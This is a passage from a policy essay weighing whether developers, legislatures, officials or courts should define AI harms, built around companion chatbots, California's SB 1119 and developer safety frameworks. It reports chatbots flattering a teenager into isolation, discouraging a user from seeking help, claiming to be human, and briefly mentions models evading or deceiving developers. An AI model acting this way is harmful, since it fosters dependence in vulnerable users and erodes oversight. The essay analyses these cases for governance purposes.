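# Who should define AI harm: developers, legislatures, state officials or courts

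## What it means to decide that an AI behaviour is a harm

Before anyone can require an AI company to prevent harm, someone has to decide which behaviours of its systems count as harms. In the United States, four groups have a claim to make that decision: the companies that build AI models, legislatures, public officials such as state attorneys general, and the courts. The question of who should decide became a practical one in 2025 and 2026, largely because of companion chatbots, which are conversational AIs that can meet a user's social needs and keep up a relationship over time. By September 2026, twelve states had passed laws on these chatbots (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers*, 2026). The laws differ in which products they cover and what they require of companies.

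In a hypothetical case, a 15-year-old falls out with friends and starts talking to a chatbot at night. The chatbot agrees with everything the teenager says. When the teenager writes that nobody at school can be trusted, it replies that this sounds right and that it will always be there to listen. Two months later, the teenager spends hours a day with it, has stopped answering friends' messages and tells their parents very little. The teenager has not attempted suicide, and the conversations contain no sexual content.

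People can accept a company's complete transcript of a teenager's conversations with its chatbot and still disagree about what happened. A parent may see a product that cut a distressed child off from help. The company's lawyer may see a lonely teenager who found a patient listener and kept coming back. An engineer would probably recognise sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of truth or the user's interests. That describes the model's behaviour, but someone with authority still has to decide whether the company had a duty to prevent the result.

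### Three decisions in one

Deciding whether an AI behaviour is a harm takes at least three separate decisions if a company is to be able to act on the answer. Most public argument conflates them.

Somebody has to name the kind of injury. In the teenager's case, it could be emotional dependence, isolation, worsening depression, or a false belief that the chatbot cares. The choice affects how the harm can be proved. Sycophancy is visible in the transcript, but a clinician has to diagnose depression, and isolation happens mostly offline, where the company can't see it.

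Whoever defines a harm also has to decide how severe and how likely it must be, and for whom. They must decide, for example, whether a fortnight of withdrawal counts or only two months, and whether to judge by the effect on an average 15-year-old or on one who was already struggling. Likelihood is hard to set a threshold for because a small share of users can still be a large number of people. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that about 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) cites this figure and puts ChatGPT's weekly users at roughly 850 million by the end of 2025, which makes 0.15% about 1.3 million people. A threshold of one user in a thousand would sound strict for most products, but a harm could affect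 hundreds of thousands of ChatGPT users and still fall below it.

Someone must also choose a safeguard. The company could remind the teenager that they are talking to a machine, limit the length of sessions, alert a parent, retrain the model to disagree more often, or keep under-16s out. Two people who agree about the injury and the threshold can still disagree about alerting parents, because in some families the parents are the reason the child is distressed.

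Different bodies can make different parts of the decision that an AI behaviour is a harm. A legislature might name "emotional dependence" in a law. An attorney general (a state's chief legal officer, usually elected) might then define how much dependence is too much, and the operator (the company offering the chatbot) might choose the safeguard. If a teenager's family sued, a court would decide whether that safeguard was good enough. Colorado's 2026 chatbot act divides the work in roughly this way. Legislators named statements to minors that "simulate emotional dependence" and told operators to find "technically feasible measures" against them, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Operator Requirements* (2026). Parents objected that wording of this sort leaves too much to the technology companies, as Wilson reported in *Parent Advocates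 Seeking AI Chatbot Protections in Colorado* (2026). They had a point, because if an operator can satisfy the law with a pop-up reminder that the teenager clicks away, the operator is deciding how much of the harm to prevent.

### The four deciders and their tools

A developer, the company that builds the model, needs no legal power to decide that a behaviour is a harm. It chooses what to train the model to do, writes usage policies, and may publish a safety framework, which sets out the severe risks it tests for and what it does about them. In *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) count twelve companies that published or updated such frameworks in 2025, and add that most risk management in the industry remains voluntary.

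A legislature decides by passing a law, called a statute. Legislators often can't or don't want to work out every detail, so they may delegate, which means giving an official the power to fill in or change what the law covers. The official usually does this through rulemaking, which means proposing a text, taking comments and adopting a final version that binds companies much as a statute does. Colorado's attorney general, for instance, took informal suggestions on chatbot rules until July 2026, filed a draft in August and set a public hearing for October 26, according to the office's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*.

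Officials can also decide case by case through enforcement actions, in which they accuse a particular company of breaking the law and seek a penalty or an order to stop. The longest-running example is the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency that enforces the federal ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. Its unfairness test covers substantial injuries that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that are not outweighed by benefits.

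Private people use lawsuits. The teenager's parents, the plaintiffs, would sue the company, the defendant, and the court would decide whether the company is liable, or legally responsible, for what went wrong. Courts also play a part in the other processes, because they hear many enforcement actions and can strike down statutes and rules.

| Decider | Instrument | Before or after injury | Who can overrule it |
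|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Model training, usage policies, safety framework | Before, with changes at any time | A legislature, official or court; until one of them acts, nobody outside the company |
| Legislature | Statute | Usually before | A governor or president, by veto; courts, on constitutional grounds; Congress, where the statute is a state's |
| Public official | Rules; enforcement actions | Rules before, enforcement usually after | Courts; the legislature, by changing the statute |
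| Court | Judgment in a lawsuit or enforcement action | Usually after | A higher court; the legislature, except on constitutional questions |

A governor or Congress can overrule a state legislature's definition of harm. In 2025 California's legislature passed AB 1064, which would have kept companion chatbots away from children if the chatbots were foreseeably capable of encouraging self-harm, among other behaviours. The governor vetoed the bill, according to the California Legislature's *Governor's Veto AB 1064 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025). Congress can displace a state's definition through preemption, the rule that federal law prevails over conflicting state law.

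The developer decides before legislatures, state officials or courts do, and its decision stands unless one of them changes it. By the time a legislator hears about the 15-year-old, somebody at the company has already chosen how agreeable the chatbot should be, whether or not they thought of it as a decision about harm.

### Rules and standards

Whoever decides that an AI behaviour is a harm must also choose how precisely to word the decision. Lawyers distinguish rules from standards. Korobkin (2000), in *Behavioral Analysis and Legal Form*, gives the speed limit as an example of a rule, because a driver who exceeds 65 miles per hour has broken the law regardless of other circumstances. "Drive at a reasonable speed" would be a standard. For chatbots, "no romantic role-play with minors" is a rule, and "no unreasonable harm" is a standard.

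*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) distinguishes the two by when they get their content. Lawmakers give a rule its content before people act, while a judge or other adjudicator gives a standard its content afterwards, when applying it to what people did. Rules generally cost more to create, but standards cost more to use, because each company has to guess what the words require and each adjudicator has to work it out again. A rule therefore tends to cost less overall when the same situation comes up often, as it generally does for a chatbot with millions of users.

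Rules miss some harms. The 15-year-old's chatbot never flirted, so it complies with a ban on romantic role-play. Legislators could add a two-hour daily limit, but that would also restrict a student who spends three hours revising for an exam with the same product. A standard against unreasonable psychological harm can cover the teenager's case without covering the student's, but it gives the company little guidance while it is building the chatbot.

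A standard also moves the decision to someone else. In *SB 1119 (Padilla) Companion Chatbots* (2026), an industry letter on a California bill about chatbots and children, the California Chamber of Commerce called defining harm perhaps "one of the most important, and difficult, tasks ahead". It objected that a test of severe emotional harm to a "reasonable child" would leave auditors, regulators, courts and companies to work out how a hypothetical child of similar age would react. The Chamber represents businesses that would prefer narrower duties, but its objection accurately describes what standards do. The bill became law in September 2026. GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) reproduces the text, which keeps the phrase "reasonable child" next to a much more rule-like entry on "expressing or simulating romantic interest in the child".

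Few real provisions are purely principles or purely rules. In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) treat the choice as a spectrum and allow each requirement to fall at a different point on it. For the most capable AI systems, they recommend starting mainly with broad principles, with regulators and outside parties closely watching how developers comply, and probably moving towards specific rules over time. They say their advice assumes, among other things, that risks are changing fast and poorly understood, and that regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at prescribing them. Someone who thinks the signs of unhealthy dependence in teenagers are already clear enough would have reason to write rules sooner.

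### What a definition controls

The wording of a legal definition of harm determines what companies do day to day. Under SB 1119, for instance, operators must summarise the results of any evaluation of each "covered harm", and independent auditors check compliance. Outsiders can report risks of those harms, and a child who suffers actual harm from a violation can sue. If legislators leave an injury out of such a definition, no one has a legal reason to test for it, and there may be no records to show that it happened.

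In *Drawing Out Legal Risks*, Mansi, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave eight lawyers invented cases about medical AI tools and asked what they would need to know. In one case, a translation tool had sent patients' private health information to an outside company. The relevant information included whether the hospital had signed the vendor contract that privacy law requires, because that affects whether the law recognises a harm at all. The study is small, but it is hard to doubt its finding that people collect the facts that the legal definition makes relevant. A company under a law that recognises only self-harm will keep records of self-harm but not of the teenager's slow withdrawal.

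The clearest evidence comes from attempts to define an "AI incident", the basic unit for anyone who wants to count AI harms. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, compare the definitions now in use, and the 15-year-old's case comes out differently under almost every one:

- The AI Incident Database, a public collection, accepts any "alleged harm or near harm event" that implicates an AI system. An allegation by the parents would be enough.
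- The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, requires that harm has actually occurred. Its list includes harm to a person's health, so the case turns on whether withdrawal from friends is a health injury.
- AIAAIC, another public repository, looks for a "sudden" event that becomes public. Two months of gradual dependence fits badly.
- The European Union's AI Act requires companies to report "serious incidents", which include death and serious harm to health. The teenager would probably fall short.
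- California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced models, covers matters such as catastrophic risk, loss of control over a model that causes death or injury, and models that deceive their own developers. The teenager's case is nowhere near it.

Even those who accept the case as an incident would have to decide whether two months of conversation is one incident or several hundred. Sidhu and colleagues list this question among the open problems. They consider some disagreement acceptable. Researchers can sort the same event under several classification schemes and learn something from each. Legal definitions are different because they determine what companies must do.

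How a harm is defined affects how many cases are counted. Mengesha and colleagues defined one chatbot harm as a conversation in which a US user seeks support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm and the system encourages those thoughts or fails to discourage them. They estimated about 2.4 million such conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. They also searched the OECD's monitor, which gathers news reports, and after removing duplicates and general commentary they found one individual case in 2024 and three in 2025. The estimates in the millions are uncertain because they apply OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT to every other chatbot, but no likely error of that kind would close a gap of about a millionfold. Part of the gap exists because most bad conversations never reach a reporter, and part comes from the difference between counting bad answers and counting deaths and injuries.

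The trend also depends on the definition. By the same estimates, the number of conversations in which users sought this kind of support tripled from about 4 million to 12 million, so the share that went wrong fell from around 60% to a third. An official who counts events would see a worsening problem, even though the falling rate would suggest that safeguards are starting to work.

US securities law requires companies registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission to disclose "material" risks, meaning those a reasonable investor would consider important. This rule was not written with AI in mind, but in effect it defines which AI harms are worth reporting. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, matched 1,901 AI incidents to the filings of the companies involved. Half the incidents belonged to a type of risk that the company had not disclosed either before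 the incident or in its next filing. Filings covered the risk type for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security breaches, but for 2% of incidents involving damage to the information ecosystem, democratic processes or the distribution of power.

Chance doesn't explain the gap. When the researchers shuffled the risk types among each company's incidents, the expected share of those social harms disclosed in advance was 29%, compared with an actual share of 1%. The data exclude private companies, including OpenAI. The share of all incidents with no matching disclosure fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026, but disclosure of the social harms barely improved. Those harms rarely give any one person a claim against the company.

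Overreliance and unsafe use, the category closest to the 15-year-old's situation, falls in between, with more than half of incidents undisclosed. Tesla warns in its filings about its driver-assistance systems, where overreliance can lead to a crash and a lawsuit. Alphabet, Meta and Snap largely have not disclosed the corresponding risks from their chatbots.

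## The case for letting developers decide

AI companies already define harm in writing. They have usage policies for customers and safety frameworks for catastrophic risks, and some also publish a specification of how the model itself should behave. These documents address different concerns, so the case of the 15-year-old with the agreeable chatbot is a serious concern under a behaviour specification but falls outside a safety framework.

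### What the documents cover

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* applies to everyone who uses the company's Claude models, including businesses that build products on them. The current version took effect on November 12, 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy*. It bans using Claude to promote suicide, self-harm or eating disorders, to harass people, or to run a product that uses deceptive techniques to cause emotional harm. Emotional dependence isn't on the list. Anthropic enforces the policy by warning, limiting or cutting off whoever breaks it, so even if dependence were listed, the penalties would make sense against a business selling a manipulative companion but not against a lonely teenager.

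Anthropic's consumer terms bar under-18s from its own apps. Anthropic explained in *Updating our Usage Policy* that other businesses may still build Claude into products for minors if they add safeguards. Its guidelines for those businesses leave much of the choice of safeguards to them because, Anthropic says, they best understand how their users behave. A teenager could therefore use Claude through another company's app, whose operator would make many of the decisions about dependence.

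OpenAI calls its behaviour specification the Model Spec. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) distinguishes hard rules, which neither users nor businesses can override, from defaults, which they can. The hard rules include extra protections for under-18s, and avoiding sycophancy is among the defaults. Anthropic's equivalent is a constitution that plays a large part in training and takes priority over the company's other guidance, according to Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*. Dataconomy's *Anthropic overhauls Claude's constitution with new safety, ethics principles* (2026) reports that under the constitution Claude should consider a user's long-term flourishing as well as their immediate interests. That standard is very broad, but it fits the teenager's case far better than a list of banned uses does.

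Safety frameworks deal with much larger events. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has thresholds for help with chemical and biological weapons, for sabotage by AI systems in high-stakes settings, and for AI that automates the work of top research teams. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's equivalent, the Preparedness Framework, defined severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

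### From a listed harm to a released model

OpenAI's work on what it calls emotional reliance shows how a company turns a definition into a product change. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes the problem as exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of real relationships, well-being or obligations. More than 170 clinicians helped with OpenAI's wider mental health work by writing ideal answers, rating responses and giving advice. OpenAI then retrained the model. On more than 1,000 difficult conversations about emotional reliance, the new version behaved as OpenAI wanted 97% of the time, up from 50% for the version released in August.

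OpenAI's *GPT-5 sensitive conversations* explains that a language model grades these tests by checking for content that OpenAI's own policies disallow. The 97% therefore measures how well the model follows OpenAI's definition, not whether anyone became less dependent on ChatGPT. Clinicians also found that the new model gave 42% fewer undesired answers than the older GPT-4o. This is better evidence, but it still concerns the model's answers rather than their effect on users.

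OpenAI added emotional reliance to the standard tests for future models. Two months later, *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) introduced principles for users aged 13 to 17, including one on encouraging offline relationships. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published with the model in September, describes how OpenAI applied those principles. OpenAI trained Astra not to engage in romantic role-play with users it knows or predicts to be under 18, and not to present itself as a substitute for real-world relationships. When a teenager shows signs of needing support, the model should encourage contact with parents, teachers, counsellors or other trusted people.

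The chatbot in the teenager's case broke these rules by agreeing that nobody at school could be trusted and offering itself instead. OpenAI's definition covers this behavior even without sexual content or talk of suicide, which many legal definitions do not.

The definition's effect on a release decision is less clear. OpenAI tested Astra against its teen standards in six categories, including emotional reliance, and reported that it beat the previous model in all of them. In the card, OpenAI uses the previous model's score as the standard for emotional reliance, which lets a company show improvement without saying how much dependence is acceptable. For cyberattacks, by contrast, Astra reached a threshold called Critical, and OpenAI's framework then required safeguards even for use inside the company.

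Anthropic's threshold for biological weapons risk is whether a model could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a weapon capable of catastrophic damage. Tests have not settled whether its models cross that threshold. Anthropic (2026) explained that its models pass most of the quick tests, so it can no longer argue that the risk is low. A long laboratory trial gave ambiguous results, and such studies take so long that stronger models are available by the end. Anthropic therefore adopted safeguards as a precaution, including classifiers (filters that block dangerous requests and answers), controls on who gets exemptions, and testers who try to break through the safeguards. It now publishes Risk Reports setting out whether it thinks the benefits of its models justify the risks, which still requires someone at the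 company to make a judgment.

Anthropic was more relaxed about a setback in psychological safety. When it released Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June 2026, it reported that the models had got worse in some respects at handling discussions of suicide and self-harm. It said it had largely dealt with the problem by updating the claude.ai system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation there, and was working on a fix in training. For the later Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reported mixed safety results and again found that the claude.ai instructions helped. This repair is quick, but it doesn't reach the products that other businesses build on Claude, because those businesses write their own system prompts. Anthropic allows teenagers only in these products.

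### Why the company might be the right decider

Developers can see patterns that outsiders can't, because they have the users' conversations. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, a figure no outsider could have produced. A legislator would hear about the 15-year-old only if the parents found the transcript, blamed the chatbot and told someone. The company can search for similar cases without waiting for a complaint.

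A developer can also act quickly on what it finds. The October version of ChatGPT's default model, which did much better on emotional reliance, came seven weeks after the August version. The definition of harm is as easy to change as the model. OpenAI says it usually writes the Model Spec to describe behaviour no more than three months ahead. If a new rule made the chatbot recommend a counsellor to every teenager who mentioned a bad day, the company could drop the rule the next month, while a legislature that had put it in a statute would have to pass another one. Adam Thierer, an analyst at the free-market R Street Institute, made a general version of this argument in *Flexible, Pro-Innovation Governance Strategies for Artificial Intelligence* (2023). He prefers "soft law", such as voluntary codes and industry standards, because it can adapt as the technology changes.

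Companies can also draw the line in different places. Anthropic keeps under-18s out of its own apps, while OpenAI admits teenagers and applies stricter rules to them. Some parents will prefer Anthropic's approach and others OpenAI's, and over time researchers could compare how teenagers fare. A mistake in a single national definition would affect every product at once. Experts also disagree about the right answers, which makes them hard to settle by statute. When clinicians rated ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations, they agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time about whether a response was desirable.

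OpenAI says it tries to keep its hard rules few for a similar reason. It argues that training models to obey or refuse according to its own view of what is good for society would mean judging morality on a very broad scale. But a default that most people never change is also a moral choice, and a distressed 15-year-old is unlikely to tell a model to disagree with them more.

The argument from choice is weaker than the argument from knowledge. Teenagers often pick their own chatbots, and this teenager may well prefer the one that agrees most. The company may also benefit from the extra hours of use. OpenAI has promised in the Model Spec to optimise responses for the user's benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site", but OpenAI decides which time is non-beneficial.

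### The sycophancy rollback

OpenAI's handling of an April 2025 update supports both sides of this argument. On April 25, the company released a new version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that flattered users and endorsed their ideas far too readily. *SpecEval* (2025), which discusses how models depart from their developers' specifications, points out that the Model Spec already prohibited this. OpenAI released the model even though it had publicly identified this behavior as harmful.

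The company explained why in a post on May 2. Some expert testers had said before the launch that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But OpenAI's tests for approving a release didn't include one specifically for sycophancy, and the results of its other tests looked good. Users in a small trial also seemed to like the new version. The company thought that a new training signal, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had weakened the signal that had been limiting sycophancy. People tend to like being agreed with, so their ratings don't reliably show whether agreement is good for them.

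OpenAI began to withdraw the update on April 28, three days after releasing it. No legislature, official or court could have done that. The company also said it would add tests for sycophancy and treat such problems as a reason to block a launch, even when other metrics looked good. In its 2026 account of the Model Spec, it acknowledged that training can teach a model to behave inconsistently with the specification, and said it treats such cases as serious bugs. Anthropic has since taken up sycophancy too, and its *Protecting well-being of users* covers that work alongside its work on suicide and self-harm.

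The rollback was impressively fast, but the flattery was also unusually easy to notice, and users complained in public almost at once. The 15-year-old's chatbot causes damage over two months of conversations that each look fairly ordinary, and the teenager has no complaints. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* lists long conversations among the situations where the company's safeguards can fall short. By October 2025 OpenAI was reporting over 95% reliability on a set of difficult long conversations, but those were about self-harm and suicide, not dependence.

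### When a company changes its own rules

In the same month as the sycophancy episode, OpenAI deliberately changed a definition by removing persuasion from the risks that its Preparedness Framework tracked as possible sources of severe harm. OpenAI said it would instead address persuasion through the Model Spec, a ban on using its tools for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of influence operations. This is a reasonable way to sort risks if the framework is only for sudden disasters, but it made a practical difference. A company tests for a tracked risk before release and has to add safeguards if the model crosses a threshold, whereas it usually enforces a usage ban after somebody has broken it.

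Anthropic's change in February 2026 went further. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* reports that the first version of the policy, from 2023, committed the company to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Version 3.0 dropped that commitment. It has one set of measures that Anthropic plans to take regardless of what its competitors do, and another that it thinks the whole industry should take. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the industry-wide recommendations alone. One executive told TIME that unilateral commitments didn't make sense if competitors were "blazing ahead", as Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported.

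Anthropic gave a fuller defence in its announcement and in the policy itself. It argued that if one careful developer stops while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. It also said that its capability thresholds had turned out to be much more ambiguous than it expected, and that some safeguards in the old policy might be impossible for any company to achieve without government help. In April, Anthropic (2026) added a clarification that it remains free to pause whenever it considers this appropriate, though a company has that freedom without any policy.

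People who follow the company disagree about how much it gave up. In a discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on the forum LessWrong, one commenter conceded that an earlier statement about delaying AI development "if needed" did not explicitly promise a unilateral pause, but thought it would be odd to read it as meaning "unless other groups are not delaying". It will be hard to hold a company to a promise if attentive readers can't agree on what it promised.

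Smaller edits can matter too. In May 2025 Anthropic first applied its stricter "ASL-3" safeguards. That same month it amended a footnote so that the matching security standard no longer covered sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee trying to steal a model. Anthropic called the revision minor, and it may have been, but the company narrowed the standard just as it had to meet it. Anthropic has kept a public log of such changes. It has also given the Long-Term Benefit Trust, one of its governance bodies, the power to request outside reviews of its Risk Reports and approve the reviewers. These are real checks, but Anthropic designed them and can change them.

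Anthropic's reasons for dropping the pause are good, and they count against leaving the decision to developers. If a company can't keep a strict limit while its rivals ignore it, then its definition of unacceptable risk depends partly on the least careful competitor. Anthropic more or less accepts this, and says in version 3.4 of its policy that the best arrangement would probably be for third parties to govern all the relevant developers and decide whether their safety arguments are adequate.

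### Laws that hold companies to their own frameworks

California and New York have tried a compromise that requires large developers to write their own frameworks and holds them to what they wrote. GovAI notes that both laws built on documents companies had already produced voluntarily.

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train models using more than 10^26 computing operations. An earlier draft would have let an official redefine "large developer", but legislators removed that power. The companies covered must publish a framework for catastrophic risk and follow it. They choose their own capability thresholds and safeguards, but the statute defines catastrophe. The model must contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage,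 in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon, a cyberattack carried out by the model without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading its developer's control. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to rewrite it on California's model. The 2026 amendments aligned the act's definition of catastrophic risk with California's, including the threshold of more than 50 people.

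This arrangement has an advantage over a voluntary promise because a company that ignores its published framework breaks the law. It also keeps the state out of technical details that may be obsolete within a year. But SB 53 lets a company change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so a company could openly drop a promise to pause without breaking the law.

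A company can also keep its best-known promises outside the documents it writes to comply with the law. Anthropic says in a footnote to its Responsible Scaling Policy that it uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning and has not adopted any statutory definition. It addresses SB 53's thresholds in separate compliance documents. This is not improper, and the plain meaning it has in mind, which includes threats to human existence, is more extreme than 50 deaths. But as a result, the policy most people discuss is not the main one that California can enforce.

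SB 53 counts deaths and injuries in a single incident, so even serious self-harm by a hundred teenagers after separate conversations would probably not meet its definition. These laws leave developers to judge harms that affect people one at a time.

### What companies disclose

A developer's inside knowledge is useful to the public only if the developer shares it or acts on it. The study by Allmendinger and colleagues tested whether developers share it, and found no matching warning in securities filings for half of 1,901 incidents. The researchers started with 9,001 incidents from three public databases, covering 2016 to September 2026, and 18,229 filings by 328 companies. They used language models to sort the incidents and the warnings in the filings into the same 24 types of risk. The 1,901 are the incidents for which a company involved had filed reports both before and after the incident.

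Companies were slow to improve their risk disclosures after incidents. Of the 1,049 incidents whose risk type was missing from earlier filings, only 9% led companies to disclose that risk by the next filing. Where filings already warned of the risk, 45% of the passages were identical after the incident and another 44% changed without adding anything about the risk. Companies themselves reported 33 of the 1,901 incidents (1.7%).

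The method favors the companies, because a general sentence about inaccurate AI output could count as a warning of a specific failure. Two independent coders checked 94 of the matches and agreed in 89 cases that the passage described the harm that had occurred. Even if a warning about any AI harm counted, 26% of incidents would have had no warning.

For a group of risks that includes privacy, discrimination and overreliance on AI, the share of incidents with no matching disclosure fell from 76% before 2024 to 30% since. The researchers can't tell whether new laws, the arrival of ChatGPT or something else caused the fall. In several cases, companies changed their products after an incident, as when Snap added safeguards to its My AI chatbot, and the researchers attribute those changes to pressure from regulators, courts or the press.

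A company could fairly reply that leaving a warning out of an investor document doesn't prove it ignored the harm or broke the law. The study also didn't examine usage policies, behaviour specifications or safety frameworks. Its biggest gap is that it omits OpenAI, which was linked to more incidents than any company in the sample except Alphabet.

OpenAI's publications on emotional reliance count in the developers' favour. The company published an estimate of how many users were affected, its test results and the rate at which its experts disagreed, though securities law required none of this. It also warned that its measurements may change enough that future figures can't be compared with past ones. An outsider who wants to know whether teenagers are becoming more dependent on ChatGPT has to rely on OpenAI to keep measuring the same thing and publishing the results.

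## The case for letting the legislature decide

When a legislature writes the definition of a harm into a statute, a company has to follow that definition even if it would prefer another, and can't revise it when it releases a new model. For example, California's SB 1119, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 10, 2026, lists fourteen things that operators must take reasonable measures to stop a companion chatbot from doing with a child. Legislators called it Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT.

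### Why elected lawmakers might be the right deciders

How attached a child should be allowed to become to a chatbot is largely a question of values. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Companion chatbots* (2026), an analysis for a hearing on July 1, reports that roughly half of teenagers use companion chatbots. It lists comfort and constant availability among the benefits, and the loss of human relationships among the risks. A psychologist could try to measure comfort and isolation in a 15-year-old who talks to a chatbot every night, but has no special authority to decide how much isolation the comfort is worth. Lawmakers have a better claim to decide because voters can remove them from office.

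Lawmakers also have to vote in public. The bill tracker run by the news outlet CalMatters (2026) shows that the Senate passed the final text of SB 1119 by 39 votes to 0 and the Assembly by 69 to 4. Any parent can look up how their representative voted, and the bill's three authors celebrated its passage under their own names in the California Senate's *A Victory for Children*. By contrast, few ChatGPT users could name the person who decided how OpenAI defines emotional reliance. The lopsided vote weakens this argument a little, because a voter who disliked the law had very few dissenting legislators to support.

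A statute also gives companies notice. An engineer can turn "claiming that the companion chatbot is sentient" into a test and run it on every new model before release. When an early version of SB 1119 switched between "child" and "user", an industry coalition that included the California Chamber of Commerce complained that businesses needed "fair warning of what the law requires". Legislators then amended the list of banned outputs to make clear that it applied to child users.

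No single official can change the text afterwards, so a new attorney general who disagrees with the list can't add to it or shorten it. An attorney general could still decline to enforce the law, but SB 1119 also allows suits by certain other public prosecutors and by children who suffer actual harm.

Industry groups are among those who hold this view, at least when the alternative is an official with discretion. The June 2026 text of SB 1119 told the attorney general to write rules for auditing chatbots. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the Chamber's coalition objected that the Legislature should define the role of audits. The coalition also asked legislators to consider replacing a ban on excessive sycophancy with bans on "specific, identifiable conduct". A company can tell when it has complied with a closed list of rules, but an official with broad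 power can keep adding requirements.

Child safety groups wanted the Legislature to decide too, though most wanted a stricter law. The committee observed that both supporters and opponents seemed to prefer ordinary legislation to the ballot measure that OpenAI and the advocacy group Common Sense Media had proposed earlier in the year.

### From SB 243 to Adam's Law

California's first companion chatbot law, SB 243, did much less. It became law on October 13, 2025, according to CalMatters' *SB 243* (2025). Operators had to disclose that a chatbot was an AI if a reasonable person might think it was human, and had to keep a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. For users they knew were minors, operators also had to disclose that the chatbot was an AI, suggest a break every three hours, and take reasonable measures to prevent sexually explicit images and keep the chatbot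 from telling the minor to engage in sexual conduct. The 15-year-old would have got the disclosure and the break reminders, but SB 243 did not address a chatbot that agreed with everything they said.

SB 243's definition of a companion chatbot has outlasted its rules for minors, and SB 1119 uses the same definition. It depends on what a system can do, not on how the company markets it. In *Adam's Law*, Eichen and Leong (2026) conclude that it probably also covers some general-purpose chatbots.

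Legislators passed a stricter bill the same year, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's AB 1064. Its ban on offering children chatbots "foreseeably capable" of harmful behaviour covered encouraging violence and having sexually explicit conversations, as well as encouraging self-harm. According to the California Legislature, the Senate had already narrowed the bill considerably, and it no longer included the standards board from its first version.

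Newsom vetoed it anyway. He called the behaviours "abhorrent" but thought such broad restrictions might "unintentionally lead to a total ban" on minors using these products. He also argued that adolescents have to learn to use AI safely, which they can't do if the law keeps them away from it.

The word "capable" makes his worry about a ban easy to understand. A language model can produce almost any text if a user pushes it hard enough, so a company could rarely show that its chatbot was incapable of a harmful reply. OpenAI's reported reliability of over 95% on difficult conversations about self-harm might have counted against it under AB 1064, because a company that has measured a failure rate can foresee more failures. Under a duty to take reasonable measures, the company could use the same figure in its defense.

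SB 1119 ended up with the second kind of duty. Senator Steve Padilla, who also authored SB 243, introduced SB 1119 in February 2026. Bauer-Kahan and Assemblymember Buffy Wicks took a matching bill through the Assembly before joining him as authors of the Senate bill.

### What the June text covered

The June version defined a "covered harm" as any of four kinds of harm from using a companion chatbot: reasonably foreseeable physical or financial harm, "severe and reasonably foreseeable psychological or emotional harm to a reasonable child", a highly offensive intrusion on legally protected privacy, and unlawful discrimination. Operators had to assess the likelihood of these harms every year and take reasonable steps to reduce the risks to children.

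That definition is a standard, and the bill combined it with something closer to a set of rules. Operators had to prevent a chatbot from doing any of ten things with a child:

- encouraging self-harm, suicidal thoughts, drug or alcohol use or disordered eating, or encouraging the child to do physical or severe emotional harm to others
- trying to diagnose or treat the child's health problems, unless it was a regulated medical device
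- engaging in obscene or sexual abuse material with the child
- depicting the child or anyone else in such material
- discouraging the child from telling a professional or appropriate adult about health or safety concerns
- discouraging breaks, or suggesting that the child needs to return frequently
- claiming to be sentient, conscious or human
- asking for gifts or purchases as necessary to maintain the relationship
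- advertising products during a conversation
- producing "excessively sycophantic" responses

Several of these items resemble reported cases. Adam Raine's family alleges that ChatGPT discouraged him from seeking their help and encouraged him to drink alcohol. The committee quotes a letter in which 42 state attorneys general described chatbots that claimed, in conversations with children, to be real humans and to feel abandoned.

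A response was sycophantic if it validated a user's preferences or desires "for the primary purpose or effect of optimizing engagement". It was "excessively sycophantic" if it was also likely to substantially undermine "the user's autonomy, decisionmaking, or choice".

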